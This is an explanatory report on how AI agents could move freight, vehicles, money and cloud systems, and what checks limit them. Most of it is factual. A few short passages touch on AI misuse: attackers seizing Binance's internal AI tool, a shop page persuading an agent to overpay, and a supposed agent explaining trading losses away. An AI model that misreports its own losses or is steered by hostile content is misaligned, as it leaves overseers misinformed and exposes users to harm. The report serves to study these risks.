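| Port of departure | A place in the yard, crane moves, the loading order | Securing containers on deck; repairs |
| Voyage | Tracking; new instructions to the captain | Running the ship |
| Port of arrival | Customs entry, release of the cargo, a collection time | Unfastening containers; inspections; sometimes handing over a paper document |
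| Road to the warehouse | A trucking company and a time slot | Driving |
| Warehouse | A storage place, a picking list, robot moves | Emptying the container; handling awkward items such as chairs |
| Delivery | A route and a delivery slot | Driving, and carrying the chairs inside |

An AI agent with access to dispatch software could move a lot of freight without driverless vehicles, because the people who move freight often follow instructions on a screen. Port Technology International's *Port Automation Horizons* (2025) describes software that schedules, routes and dispatches trucks with human drivers inside a terminal. A driver who receives a container number and a collection time has little reason to wonder who sent the instruction.

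Not all of the companies' computers exchange data directly yet. The Digital Container Shipping Association (DCSA), which writes data standards for the industry, has standards for sending a booking, shipping instructions and a container's weight from machine to machine. No API standard for releasing imported cargo existed when DCSA (2026) published its plans for the year, and work on one was due to begin in June. Companies still email much of the data in spreadsheets, which staff retype. These emails interrupt automation that relies on conventional software, but an agent can read a spreadsheet and fill in the next form, so they are less of an obstacle than they used to be.

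Paper is a firmer obstacle because whoever holds the original bill of lading can claim the goods, so a bank may keep it until the buyer pays. According to DCSA's *Bill of Lading standard*, companies that use originals have to courier them to the importer, who presents them to collect the cargo. Electronic bills made up about 2% of the total in 2022 and 4% in 2024, by DCSA's figures, and the Company of Master Mariners of Australia puts the 2025 share at 11%. The share could now rise faster because, DCSA reports, five platforms adopted a common framework for exchanging electronic bills in June 2026. Before that, a bill could not leave the platform that issued it, so everyone involved in a shipment had to use the same platform. Many shipments already avoid the problem by using a sea waybill, which nobody has to present.

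### Cranes and shelves that move themselves

Every large container terminal has an operating system that decides where each container goes and which machine moves it. A driver carries out these instructions at an ordinary terminal, while the crane or vehicle receives them directly at an automated one.

*Automated Container Terminals, 2025*, from the online textbook Port Economics, Management and Policy, lists 76 automated terminals among about 850 main container terminals, or 9%. They tend to be big, so they cover 14.7% of the total area. In 50 of the 76, only the cranes that stack containers in the yard are automated. The rest also automate the vehicles that carry containers, and some have ship-to-shore cranes that run by themselves or under remote control. Terminals of this last type have grown fastest since 2021, according to the same textbook's *Cumulative Number of Automated Terminals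 and Automated Surface*.

China had 60 automated terminals as of 2025, 30 of them for containers (Xinhua's *China home to eight of world's top 10 ports by cargo throughput* (2026)). Those 30 are about 40% of the world's automated container terminals if Chinese officials and the textbook define automation the same way, which is uncertain. The transport ministry expects China to have more than 90 automated terminals of all kinds by 2030, with almost nobody on site for the core work. Staff at some terminals already control equipment from more than 30 kilometres away, according to the Chinese news site 中国网's *我国已经建成自动化码头60座 设备控制系统等打破国外技术垄断* (2026).

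The United States has moved more slowly. According to SupplyChainBrain, GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found in 2024 that all ten of the largest US container ports used some automation, but more of them had automated paperwork and scheduling than cargo handling. One reason is that unions fear job losses. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted by 凤凰网 in *全球贸易的底层赛道，中国智慧港口技术出海记* (2026), considers the absence of independent unions a key reason for China's speed. The number of cranes a computer can move therefore depends partly on labour negotiations.

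Automated port equipment also operates in limited areas. Robotics and Automation News' *Autonomous straddle carriers, cranes, and internal terminal vehicles* (2026) describes most ports as partly automated, with supervised yard machines and vehicles kept to tightly restricted zones. According to S&P Global, barriers at a terminal in Norfolk, Virginia, separate the stacking cranes from truck drivers and dockworkers. A wrong command there is more likely to damage cargo than to injure someone.

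Warehouses have far more robots than ports do. Amazon announced in mid-2025 that it had deployed one million robots across more than 300 sites. Many of them carry shelves to a worker, who picks out the item. Central software chooses the shelf, the robot and the worker's next task, so a wrong entry in the stock records can cause a robot to bring the worker a shelf that doesn't hold the item.

### What a remote command can do to a car

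Manufacturers can change the software in cars they sold years ago. In December 2023 Tesla recalled just over two million cars in the United States to alter its driver-assistance system, mainly by sending them new software. Such an update reaches a whole fleet at once, much as an inverter manufacturer's firmware does, though it is very different from steering a car remotely. It is unclear how many of the world's connected cars would accept a command that affects how they drive. Most everyday remote functions are things like unlocking, heating and charging.

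Driverless taxis depend on remote systems more continuously. Waymo, the largest US operator, was giving more than half a million rides a week in November 2026, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...*. When a car can't decide how to proceed, it sends a request to a remote worker, who might confirm that a lane is closed or suggest a way round but can't steer the car. In February 2026 Waymo had about 70 of these workers on duty at any time, and only a separate US team that handles crashes and safety incidents could move a stopped car, according to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026).

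Waymo and six other companies refused to tell Senator Edward J. Markey's office how often remote workers step in, according to the office's report, *Remote Back Seat Operators*. Waymo's staffing gives a rough upper limit on their involvement. Seventy people on duty at all times supply about 11,800 hours of work a week, and the company was giving about 400,000 rides a week at the time. Even if the workers were never idle, each ride would get less than two minutes of their attention on average, so the cars evidently do nearly all the driving.

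All seven companies told Markey's office that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. But federal investigators found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after relying on incorrect information from a remote worker. The incident shows that someone who can't steer a car can still influence its movements by wrongly answering a question its software can't settle, though one case isn't enough to establish how often this happens.

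Tesla is the only one of the seven companies whose remote staff can take over a car and drive it, at up to 10 miles per hour. The companies mostly reported delays of 100 to 300 milliseconds between car and remote worker. Markey's office cites research suggesting that a 300-millisecond delay can make remote driving dangerous, though it matters much less when staff are advising a stationary car. Many of the cars are designed to pull over when the connection fails or becomes too slow. That is sensible for one car, but a network failure could leave many of them at the roadside at once. Something similar happened during a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, when Waymo's cars sent so many requests about dark traffic lights that a backlog formed and some cars held up traffic.

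The rules about where a driverless fleet can go may be the most powerful control over it. On 11 November 2026 California's motor vehicle department barred Waymo from freeways, calling its driverless operations there "an imminent hazard to public safety". The cars had repeatedly entered construction zones, according to Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, and one had tried to pass a highway patrol vehicle that was slowing traffic (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*). Waymo then stopped freeway rides everywhere, for the second time that year, but continued city rides. It had offered freeway rides in five of its 13 operating areas, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where the Californian order didn't apply (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). Waymo could restrict its whole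 fleet remotely, and anyone who gained the same authority could presumably lift a restriction as easily.

### When the goods are ready and the order is missing

Since 2016, an international rule has prohibited ship captains from loading a packed container without a verified weight. For cargo bound for the United States, customs must also receive the details electronically at least 24 hours before loading. Each message is only a few lines of text, but a container missing a required message stays at the port.

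False messages can do harm too. Drug traffickers have collected containers from large European ports by using release codes that belonged to somebody else. The terminal's equipment worked correctly and handed over the containers. No safety system would catch this, because a container leaving on the wrong truck looks like any other departure.

Maersk, the Danish shipping group, lost its ordering systems on 27 June 2017, when malware aimed at Ukraine spread around the world. Its ships could still sail, but the company struggled to take bookings. Trucks queued outside several terminals because staff couldn't tell which container was which. Employees took orders through personal email and messaging apps and kept records on paper. Maersk's chairman later said the company had rebuilt 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs in ten days, and that volumes had fallen by only 20% in the meantime. The attack cost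 it between $250 million and $300 million.

DP World Australia, which handles about 40% of the country's container trade, had a shorter but more complete stoppage. It detected an intruder on 10 November 2023 and disconnected its terminals in four cities from the internet. Cranes could still unload ships, but trucks could not enter or leave. The company seems to have had no manual way to run the gates at close to normal volume, so about 30,000 containers were waiting in the yards when the terminals reopened after three days. Clearing them took another week.

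United Natural Foods (UNFI), an American wholesaler that supplies Whole Foods and other grocers, found an intruder on 5 June 2025 and took systems offline. It switched to processing orders by hand (Cybersecurity Dive), and some shops tracked deliveries with pen and paper (The Record). By 13 June most of its distribution centres were shipping again, and on 26 June UNFI (2025) announced it had restored its core systems. The manual work cost about $20 million in extra labour, spoiled food and inefficiency, according to Distribution Strategy Group's *UNFI Restores Operations After Cyberattack, Cuts Profit Outlook for Fiscal 2025* (2025).

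SecurityWeek reports that the company estimated its lost sales at $350 million to $400 million. It normally sells a little over $8 billion a quarter, so the loss was roughly a fifth of three weeks' sales. That is close to Maersk's 20%, though the two companies measured different things. Both could replace much of their order-taking with people on telephones, because a customer can simply say what they want, such as 40 cases of soup.

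Jaguar Land Rover had no such substitute. After a cyber attack at the end of August 2025, the carmaker shut down its own computer systems (CIR Magazine's *Cyber attack halts production at Jaguar Land Rover*). Its three main British plants stopped for about five weeks and lost production of about 5,000 vehicles a week, though dealers stayed open (NFDA's *Cyber attack on JLR triggers £1.9bn economic impact* (2025)). A modern car plant builds vehicles to individual specifications, and parts must arrive in the order the line needs them, which nobody can coordinate by telephone. The Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British non-profit, put the cost to the economy at £1.9 billion and the number of affected organisations at more than 5,000 (Computer Weekly's *Jaguar Land Rover attack to cost UK £1.9bn, say cyber monitors*). Many of these were suppliers whose factories still worked but who had nobody to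 deliver to.

Passengers also depend on ordering systems. On 19 September 2025, ransomware disabled check-in software that Collins Aerospace supplies to airports including Heathrow, Brussels and Berlin. Staff wrote out boarding passes and baggage labels by hand, and some airports were still doing part of this work manually several days later. Brussels asked airlines to cancel about half of one day's departures. Like the network fault that grounded US flights in November 2026, the attack kept airworthy aircraft on the ground.

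Like Colonial Pipeline, most of these companies shut down at least some of their own systems as a precaution. How much such a shutdown costs may depend more on how long the company takes to trust its records again than on the damage done by the intruder or misbehaving AI agent that prompted it.

### AI agents that book trucks

Freight brokers, who find trucking firms for companies with goods to move, were early users of AI agents. Brokers spend much of their day on phone calls and emails about prices, collection times and late trucks. An agent that can make a phone call doesn't need the trucking firm to have an API or even a website, which may help explain why Stein found so few public tools for transport and logistics.

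The most detailed figures on use come from C.H. Robinson (2026), a large American broker with 75,000 customers. In March 2026 it reported hundreds of agents that quote prices in 32 seconds, process orders in 90 seconds and arrange appointments at 42,000 locations. It also compared truck shipments over two years and found that those with AI-handled orders and appointments reached the market 11% faster on average and were collected on time 7% more often. The company calls these associations. Its agents may have received the simpler shipments, which would have gone more smoothly anyway. In October it announced further agents for international freight (The STAT Trade Times' *C.H. Robinson launches AI agents to reduce global freight delays* (2026)), but the announcement does not show how much they are used.

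Fura Freight, a much smaller broker, says its agent Donna handles more than 40% of its bookings. Donna checks that a trucking firm meets the rules, negotiates the rate by phone and makes the booking, and a team leader confirms the negotiated result. The chief executive, who wants to buy more companies, expects the share to reach 90% by the end of 2027 (葉, 2026, *美國 Fura Freight：AI 明年將包辦九成貨運預訂*).

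Software suppliers' claims are harder to assess. Augment, which sells an agent called Augie that quotes prices, books loads and tracks shipments, raised $100 million on 1 December 2026. It said its logistics customers together manage $100 billion of freight, but that figure measures the customers' size, not how much of the freight Augie handles. Hatzis (2026), in *Augment raises $100 million to expand AI agents across freight and distribution*, reports that the chief executive would not say how many customers were using Augie in production. Some products may not contain an agent. Hill (2026), in *The AI your tech company is selling you isn’t AI*, argues that many "AI dispatch" tools for trucking only apply fixed rules.

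Several suppliers advertise human control as part of the product. Aura Dispatch (2026) sells small trucking fleets an agent that scans thousands of loads and calls brokers for rates, while a dispatcher makes the final choice. Loadsmart (2026) offers agents supported by experienced freight staff. Grand Island Express, a Nebraska trucking firm, uses AI to help with dispatch but leaves the decisions to people. Its revenue rose by 25% without adding trucks (Lockridge, 2026, *Deen Albert*), so keeping people in charge does not seem to have hurt the business much.

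The protection a final check gives depends on what the person checking can see. Fura's team leader can tell whether a rate is too high, but may not notice that the agent has sent the truck to the wrong warehouse. A single mistake like that is usually easy to fix, because somebody at the loading dock is expecting the truck and will call when it doesn't come. If an agent made the same mistake in a thousand bookings overnight, people at a thousand docks would be calling in the morning, and the staff who used to sort out such problems by phone may have moved to other jobs by then.

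## Payments, trading and digital money

Whether anyone can undo a mistaken payment depends mainly on which system carried the money. A shopper can dispute a card purchase months later, but nobody can recall a bitcoin transfer after the first hour or so. All of these systems already take instructions from software, so an AI agent can move money without new equipment if it has an account, authority to use it and a way through the checks that banks, brokers and exchanges make.

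### Who can send money, and who can get it back

| System | Who can send instructions by software | When it becomes final | What can reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards | Shops and apps that hold the customer's card details or a substitute for them | Approval in seconds; the shop gets the money days later | A refund, or a dispute through the card issuer, often for about 120 days |
| Instant bank transfers | The customer, or a licensed company the customer has authorised | Seconds | Usually only the recipient's cooperation |
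| Large transfers between banks | Institutions with an account at the central bank | Immediately | A new payment from the recipient |
| Share trading | Brokers that belong to an exchange, and their customers through them | Binding at once; in the US, shares and money change hands the next business day | The exchange can cancel trades at clearly wrong prices |
| Cryptocurrency | Anyone who holds the wallet's private key | Seconds to about an hour | Usually nothing; issuers of some coins can freeze them |

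Visa processed 281 billion transactions in its latest financial year, 9% more than the year before (Hobart-Williams, *Visa targets more agentic commerce amid thin transactions*, 2026). Visa Direct, its service for sending money to a card or account, is growing faster, with quarterly transactions up 23% (PYMNTS, *Visa Credentials Reach 5.2 Billion as Network Expands Into Agentic Commerce*, 2026).

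Under open banking, banks let licensed companies connect to customers' accounts through an API if the customers agree. Some of these companies only read balances, while others can start payments. In Britain the customer normally approves each payment in the bank's own app, but one approval can also cover a series of later payments up to a set amount. An AI agent could then make those payments without asking the customer again. Open Banking Limited, which maintains the British standards, counted 31 million open banking payments in March 2025, 70% more than a year earlier.

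India's instant payment system, UPI, passed 20 billion payments a month in August 2025, about a third more than in August 2024. Since October 2025, euro-area banks have had to offer transfers that arrive within ten seconds. Such fast transfers leave little time to stop a fraud, so Britain has concentrated on who bears the loss. Its banks must normally refund up to £85,000 to victims who were tricked into making a transfer, even if the banks can't recover the money.

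Ordinary companies and households can't send instructions directly to a central bank's system for large transfers. They have to ask a bank that has an account at the central bank. The US Federal Reserve's system, Fedwire, carried about 210 million transfers worth more than $1,000 trillion in 2024, up from about 193 million transfers in 2023. For payments between countries, banks usually exchange instructions through SWIFT, a messaging network that links more than 11,000 institutions but holds no money.

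Investors reach a stock exchange through a broker, and many brokers let software place orders through an API. The broker checks each order and passes it to the exchange, where a match binds the buyer and seller within a fraction of a second. DTCC, the company that settles most US share trades, processed securities transactions worth $3.7 quadrillion in 2024, up from $3 quadrillion in 2023. The day between trade and settlement gives firms time to correct their records, but a trader who regrets a purchase has to sell the shares at the market price.

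Cryptocurrency needs no bank or broker. Whoever holds a wallet's private key, a long secret number, can sign a transfer, and software can create a new wallet instantly without proving anyone's identity. Cryptocurrency is the only system in the table in which an agent could open its own account. Stablecoins are tokens that companies back with reserves so that each stays worth a dollar. Their total value passed $300 billion in October 2025, up from about $200 billion at the start of the year. Issuers can often freeze these tokens, which nobody can do with bitcoin.

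### How agents pay in late 2026

The card networks have adapted their phone-payment tokens for AI agents. A token is a number that the shop receives in place of the customer's card number, and the network can restrict or cancel it. Mastercard introduced Agent Pay in 2025. Its tokens belong to a specific user, carry spending rules that the user sets and leave a record of what the user intended, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Mastercard Anticipates Surge in AI Agents Driving Digital Commerce*. Visa has a similar scheme. Nearly 50 AI companies are connected to it, and about twice as many are expected in the coming months.

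In September 2025, OpenAI and the payments company Stripe published the Agentic Commerce Protocol, a standard that let people buy things inside ChatGPT. OpenAI pulled back from this first attempt at checkout in March 2026. Only between a dozen and about 30 of Shopify's millions of merchants had started using it, according to Forrester's *What It Means That The Leader In "Agentic Commerce" Just Pulled Back*. Walmart found that shoppers completed purchases inside ChatGPT a third as often as shoppers sent to Walmart's own website (Axios' *Retailers split on AI checkout options amid mixed results* (2026)). The payments seem to have worked, so the main obstacle was probably that few shops and shoppers wanted to use them.

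In June 2026 Visa connected its payment network to ChatGPT (ABC News' *Visa plugs its payment network into ChatGPT* (2026)). On 13 November OpenAI launched a wallet for its agents with Visa, Mastercard and American Express, available first to US subscribers of ChatGPT Pro through dots, OpenAI's personal agents. The user adds a card once, then reviews the items, the total and the chosen card before each purchase and approves it with a face or fingerprint scan. The card network then issues a token, so neither the agent nor the shop sees the real card number, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet With Amex, Mastercard and Visa* (2026).

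The face scan requires a person, but OpenAI expects people to hand over more of the buying in time, and some shops ban agents altogether (Steele (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases*). Shops that allow agents may still block honest ones by accident, because fraud filters look for behaviour that doesn't seem human (Pogorelec (2026), in *ChatGPT Wallet lets agents pay without seeing your card number*). OpenAI tells businesses that they need to adjust both their websites and their risk systems (*Introducing ChatGPT Wallet*, 2026).

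Coinbase, an American cryptocurrency exchange, helped develop a different kind of scheme, x402, for payments between programs. The name comes from the web status code 402, "Payment Required", which engineers reserved in the 1990s but hardly anyone used. A program requests something, such as a piece of data, and the server replies with a price. The program signs a payment authorisation and repeats the request. An intermediary checks the signature and records the transfer on a blockchain, the shared ledger of a cryptocurrency. No person approves the individual payment, so the simplest spending limit is the amount the owner puts in the program's wallet.

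### Recording what the user agreed to

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) deals with purchases that an agent makes when its user isn't there to approve them. Signed documents called mandates record what the user allowed, so that a shop or card network can check a purchase against them. The protocol doesn't move the money itself.

Suppose someone wants a particular pair of walking boots if the price falls below $150 by Friday. Under the rules in AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the purchase could go like this:

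1. The agent drafts two open mandates, one for what it may buy and one for how it may pay.
2. The user reads and approves them on a trusted screen, which must run on ordinary code and not on a language model. The mandates name the agent's own digital key, so no other agent can use them, and they should expire as soon as the task allows.
3. On Wednesday the price drops to $140. The shop sends the agent a signed checkout that lists the boots and the price.
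4. The agent signs two closed mandates, tied to that exact checkout by a kind of digital fingerprint. If anyone changes the price or the item afterwards, the fingerprint no longer matches.
5. The company that holds the user's card details checks the payment mandate against the user's limits and releases a payment credential.
6. The shop checks the other mandate, takes the payment and returns a signed receipt.

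If the user is present, the process is shorter, because the user approves the finished checkout directly.

The important safeguard is that ordinary code makes every check. A shop's web page may persuade an agent that $400 boots are a bargain, but the payment company's software will still reject the purchase. The software can only enforce limits that somebody wrote down, though. If the agent leaves the shoe size out of the mandate and the user doesn't notice, boots in the wrong size will pass every check. A dishonest seller could also take any amount up to $150. The protocol forbids an agent from using an open mandate for a second purchase unless the first attempt failed. Since AP2 treats the agent as a potential attacker, the companies doing the checks would presumably need their own record of used mandates to enforce this.

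Mastercard and Google have developed a companion framework, Verifiable Intent, which turns the user's permission into evidence that a bank can check for itself. The FIDO Alliance is an industry body best known for its login standards. Its chief technology officer, Kaushik, explains that each party sees only the part of the evidence it needs. The shop might see the limit on the boots while the card issuer sees the budget. The alliance now has both designs, and members from Mastercard and Visa chair its group that writes the payment standards (FIDO Alliance).

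It is still unsettled who pays when an agent makes a mistake. Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground up*, a summary of research with the data company Artemis, lists four candidates: the user, the company that runs the agent, the developer of the model and the shop. Existing rules for disputes assume one order placed by one person, so they don't fit an agent that makes thousands of payments an hour, some of them to other agents.

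### How much agents spend

Agents still make only a tiny share of payments. Visa's chief executive, Ryan McInerney, told investors in October 2026 that he expected agents' payments to remain "very small" next to the rest of Visa's business over the following year. Hobart-Williams reports that research Mastercard cited in July put agents' share of online purchases worldwide at 0.4% by number and 0.2% by value. Those figures may overstate how much agents pay for, because an agent can be involved in a purchase that a person pays for.

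The best public data are on x402, because anyone can read the blockchains it uses. In *Who's Actually Paying?*, an analysis for the blockchain data company TRM Labs, Hodge (2026) found 198.9 million payments worth $52.7 million since May 2025, or about 26 cents each. Almost all of the money was in one stablecoin, USDC. Hodge then removed payments that people made to themselves, large flows from one or two payers, and sellers with fewer than ten customers, which left $25.6 million, about half the original value.

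Much of the rest probably came from ordinary scripts. A scheduled program and an AI agent leave the same trace on a blockchain, so Hodge used two tests based on how payers behaved. The looser test counted anyone who made small payments of varying size. The stricter test also required that the pattern last for months and that the payer either appear in a public register of agents or pay more than one seller. Of the $25.6 million paid over 16 months, 7.5% (about $1.9 million) passed the looser test and 0.6% (about $150,000) passed the stricter one. These figures could be too low, since an agent that buys the same service at the same price every day would look like a script.

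Other analysts have also discarded most of the headline volume. a16z crypto's *The honest number behind AI agent payments* cites a reported $24 million for one 30-day period, which fell to $1.6 million after an Artemis analyst removed money that circulated between related wallets. a16z invests in the industry and would have reason to prefer the larger number. Visa's research with Artemis counted 109.6 million payments, worth $15 million in total, up to 21 April 2026. Visa describes the average payment as a fraction of a cent, but its totals work out at about 14 cents. A rival scheme from Stripe and Tempo, a blockchain company, handled about $25,000 in its first few weeks.

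### What British authorities are watching

Stein used payments to test whether a government could spot a change in agents' abilities early. The number of public MCP servers with at least one payment tool rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. Some of the growth was in tools for cryptocurrency payments, which worry regulators because they have less oversight and are harder to reverse.

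Payment tools grew 34-fold while public tools of all kinds grew about 36-fold over the same period, so developers seem to have added payment tools roughly as fast as other tools. The language model's labels are also fairly uncertain. Six human checkers agreed with them 83% of the time, with a kappa of 0.42, which is only moderate agreement. The count is a poor guide to how much money agents move, because it covers servers that could make a payment, whether or not they do. Hodge found that a fair number of agents were paying through x402 in 2026, but that together they moved only about $5,000 to $11,000 a month.

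The work was part of a trial monitoring project with the UK's financial authorities and continues as a collaboration between the AI Security Institute and the Bank of England. It's meant to show officials where to look more closely, such as which companies to interview or ask for usage data. Stein proposes that regulators later track agents' share of all transactions, whether their activity is concentrated in particular markets or hours, and how similar their actions are. Payment companies and exchanges hold most of this data, so regulators would need their help.

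### Checks on people, payments and trades

A bank verifies a customer's identity before opening an account, so an agent normally has to use a person's or company's account. In Britain and the EU, the customer must confirm many electronic payments with two kinds of proof, such as a phone and a fingerprint. Most accounts have a spending limit. Companies often require one employee to enter a large payment and another to approve it, though people who approve many requests may stop reading them.

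Share trading is too fast for a person to approve every order, so brokers set limits in advance on order size and the amount of money at risk, and software blocks any order that would exceed them. US exchanges pause trading in a single share for five minutes if its price moves too far too quickly. If the S&P 500 index falls 7% in a day, they normally stop all share trading for 15 minutes, as happened four times in March 2020.

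On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, a broker that handled about 10% of trading in US-listed shares, began using new trading software that its technicians had failed to install on one of eight servers. While handling 212 customer orders, old code on that server failed to register when it had traded enough, and it sent more than 4 million orders in about 45 minutes. Knight had a trading limit, but nobody had connected it to the orders, and the firm lost more than $460 million.

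The SEC, the US securities regulator, found that Knight's systems had sent staff 97 emails mentioning the fault before the market opened. Nobody acted on them, because the firm didn't treat such messages as alerts. Staff then made matters worse by removing the new software from the seven servers where it worked. The account where the unwanted shares accumulated had a $2 million limit, but no automatic control enforced it. The New York Stock Exchange cancelled trades in only six of about 150 affected stocks. A market-wide pause wouldn't have helped either, because the overall index hardly moved.

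Knight's program was simple and had no goals of its own. An AI agent might notice the problem or might explain the losses away, but people would be just as slow to intervene. US rules already required brokers to have automatic limits in 2012, and the SEC first enforced those rules in the Knight case.

Human and automatic checks stopped most of the attempted theft from Bangladesh's central bank in February 2016. Criminals sent 35 false instructions over SWIFT, asking the Federal Reserve Bank of New York to pay out $951 million from Bangladesh Bank's account. The New York Fed blocked 30 of them, worth about $850 million, and paid the other five, worth $101 million. An intermediary bank questioned a misspelt name in a $20 million transfer to Sri Lanka, and Bangladesh got that money back. The remaining $81 million reached accounts in the Philippines.

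Some of this success was luck. Several instructions attracted attention because they contained the word Jupiter, which was part of a bank branch's address but also the name of an unrelated company under sanctions. The New York Fed's questions about the payments reached Bangladesh Bank at the weekend. Requests to stop the money reached the Philippine bank during a public holiday, and most of it left the accounts when the bank reopened. Only about $15 million came back from the Philippines in the following months.

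Checks stopped or recovered nearly 92% of the attempted theft, but it was still one of the largest bank thefts on record. The instructions came from the central bank's real SWIFT account, so they passed the first check, which was for valid credentials. Separate reviews of the payments by other institutions helped. Misspellings are a poor safeguard for the future because language models rarely make them.

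### The Binance theft and the argument about AI

In late October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The previous record for a crypto theft was $1.4 billion, according to AiSeek's *Binance says about $6.3 billion was stolen in the largest crypto hack* (2026). Binance said on 3 November that the intrusion had lasted months and that the attackers had taken control of one of its internal AI tools during that time, as EconoTimes' *Binance Traces $6.34 Billion Theft to Months-Long Intrusion Campaign* (2026) reports.

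People disagree about how much the AI tool mattered. Eric Schiffer, quoted in *Expert warns of 'AI hacking bloodbath' following massive Binance cryptocurrency theft* (Sinkewicz, 2026), thought the theft marked the start of a wave of AI hacking. *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Binance said the internal AI tool was only one of several means the attackers used. *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened* (Landymore, 2026) blames employees' "vibe coding", or programming by telling an AI what to write.

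Binance's account is better evidence than Schiffer's warning, because he spoke on 30 October, before the company had explained what happened. In that account, the AI tool helped the attackers gain access but didn't plan or run the theft. Outsiders still can't tell whether the attackers would have reached the money without it, and Binance may not know either. Either way, an internal AI tool with broad access is as valuable to an intruder as a senior employee's login, so the practical lesson for other companies is much the same.

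The system itself had no way to reverse the transfers, so recovery depended on companies that could block the funds, such as other exchanges and coin issuers, acting faster than the thieves could move them. Binance said that $2.85 billion, about 45% of the total, had been frozen or intercepted. It also said it had replenished 98% of the affected tokens by 31 October. Most of that can't have come from funds recovered from the thieves, so customers were protected mainly by the size of Binance's reserves, and a smaller exchange might have collapsed.

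### If many agents move money at once

Limits on individual customers don't prevent large combined withdrawals. Suppose a bank has a million customers whose agents look after their savings, and each agent may move up to £5,000 a day. If all the agents read the same bad news about the bank, they could withdraw £5 billion in a day without breaking any rules. Stein mentions this possibility, which some researchers call an "agent bank run", and says agents are likely to act alike because many of them run on the same few language models. A faulty update to one model could affect all the agents built on it.

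Bank customers have already come close to this without agents. On 9 March 2023 they withdrew $42 billion from Silicon Valley Bank, about a quarter of its deposits, and had asked for another $100 billion by the next morning, when regulators closed the bank. Many of the customers were start-ups that had the same investors and heard the same warnings. Trading programs have also produced sudden collapses. On 6 May 2010 US share prices fell by several per cent within minutes and then recovered most of the loss. A five-second pause in one futures market helped stop the fall, and exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades.

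Some evidence suggests that language models would herd less than people. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (2025), Federal Reserve economists Anne Lundgaard Hansen and Seung Jung Lee repeated a laboratory experiment on herding with AI models in place of human traders. The models relied more on their own information and followed the crowd less than people had. But the experiment required each model to receive different private information. Agents that all read the same news story could independently reach the same conclusion, which would affect a bank just as if they had copied each other.

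For now, agents control too little money to cause a bank run. They account for only 0.2% of online spending, and Stein calls such risks mostly theoretical. In a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, only 2% of financial firms' uses of AI involved fully autonomous decisions. These figures could change quickly, though, and they leave out people who move their savings on a chatbot's advice. About 1.2 billion people use ChatGPT every week. If it gave many of them the same advice about a bank, they could act on it through their ordinary banking apps, and the payments would look like any others.

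The protections against this are stronger in share trading than in banking. An exchange can halt all trading for 15 minutes while people find out what is happening. In banking, deposit insurance gives most households little reason to join a run. Banks can also borrow from the central bank, but instant transfers no longer leave enough time to arrange a loan. British banks may hold a payment for up to 72 hours if they suspect fraud, but that power doesn't cover customers who just want to move their savings to another bank.

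## Telecoms, cloud services and messages to people

Banks, freight companies and water utilities send many of their commands over other companies' networks, often from rented computers. So an error in a mobile network or a large cloud service can stop payments, dispatch software and pump controls at the same time. The same networks carry messages and calls to people, who can do physical work that no machine on the site can.

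### From a cloud account to a pump

Suppose an irrigation company has pumps along a remote canal. It rents servers from a cloud provider to run its control software, and each pump's controller has a mobile modem. When an employee starts a pump, or an AI agent does so with the employee's login, the command goes through several companies' systems:

1. The cloud provider's sign-in service checks the login, and the control software prepares the command on one of the provider's servers.
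2. The software looks up the name of the carrier's entry point to find its numerical address.
3. One or more internet networks carry the command to that address.
4. The carrier checks that the modem's SIM card is active, and a mast near the canal transmits the command by radio.
5. The modem passes the command to the controller, which starts the pump.

The irrigation company owns only the equipment in the last step. If any earlier step fails, the employee can't start the pump, even though the pump itself works. A pump that is already running will probably keep running, because the controller follows its last instruction.

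Someone with authority over a shared network usually has more power to block commands than to issue them. If a company properly encrypts its commands to a remote pump, an engineer at the mobile carrier can suspend the pump's SIM card but can't start the pump. An administrator of the company's cloud account can potentially both block and issue commands, because the control software runs there.

### What software can change in the shared networks

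| Layer | What software can request | Who has the authority |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud services | Creating, changing or deleting servers, stored data and user accounts | The customer's administrators; the provider's engineers |
| Internet names | Pointing a web address to a different server, or to none | The owner of the name; the companies that register names and run endings such as .com |
| Internet routing | Announcing which addresses a network can deliver traffic to | Engineers at each of tens of thousands of networks |
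| Mobile networks | Activating or suspending a SIM card; giving a connection priority; checking a phone's location | The carrier; business customers for their own SIM cards; approved developers for some functions |
| Satellite links | Switching terminals on or off; moving capacity; updating terminals' software | The satellite operator; customers for their own subscriptions |

Cloud services are probably the easiest of these for an agent to operate, because customers manage nearly everything in them through APIs and most of the agent tools Stein counted are for software and IT work. An agent with an administrator's credentials could delete a company's servers in minutes. How long the damage lasts depends on the backups. In May 2024, a mistake in setting up a service at Google Cloud deleted systems belonging to UniSuper, an Australian pension fund, and more than half a million members couldn't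 see their accounts for about a week. UniSuper had backups with another provider, which helped it recover.

Three companies receive most of the money that businesses spend on cloud infrastructure. In the third quarter of 2026, Amazon had 26% of the market, Microsoft 19% and Google 16% (Haranas, *Cloud Market Share Q3*, 2026). Their combined share of 61% is the same as in 2023 and slightly lower than the 63% in Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025). Spending grew from $68 billion to $168 billion a quarter over those three years, which means much more now depends on the same three companies. Some of the growth is spending on AI, and the figures don't measure how many essential services would stop if one of the three failed.

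Networks run internet routing jointly. Each network announces which addresses it can reach, and its neighbours pass the announcements on. In 2008 Pakistan's national telecoms company tried to block YouTube within the country, but its announcement spread abroad and made the site unreachable in much of the world for about two hours. Many networks now check announcements against signed records, which makes a repeat less likely. A company can also disconnect itself by mistake, as Facebook did in October 2021. A maintenance command cut the links between its data centres, and its domain name servers then withdrew their routes. Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp were unreachable for about six hours, and engineers had to go to the data centres because the fault had also disabled their remote tools.

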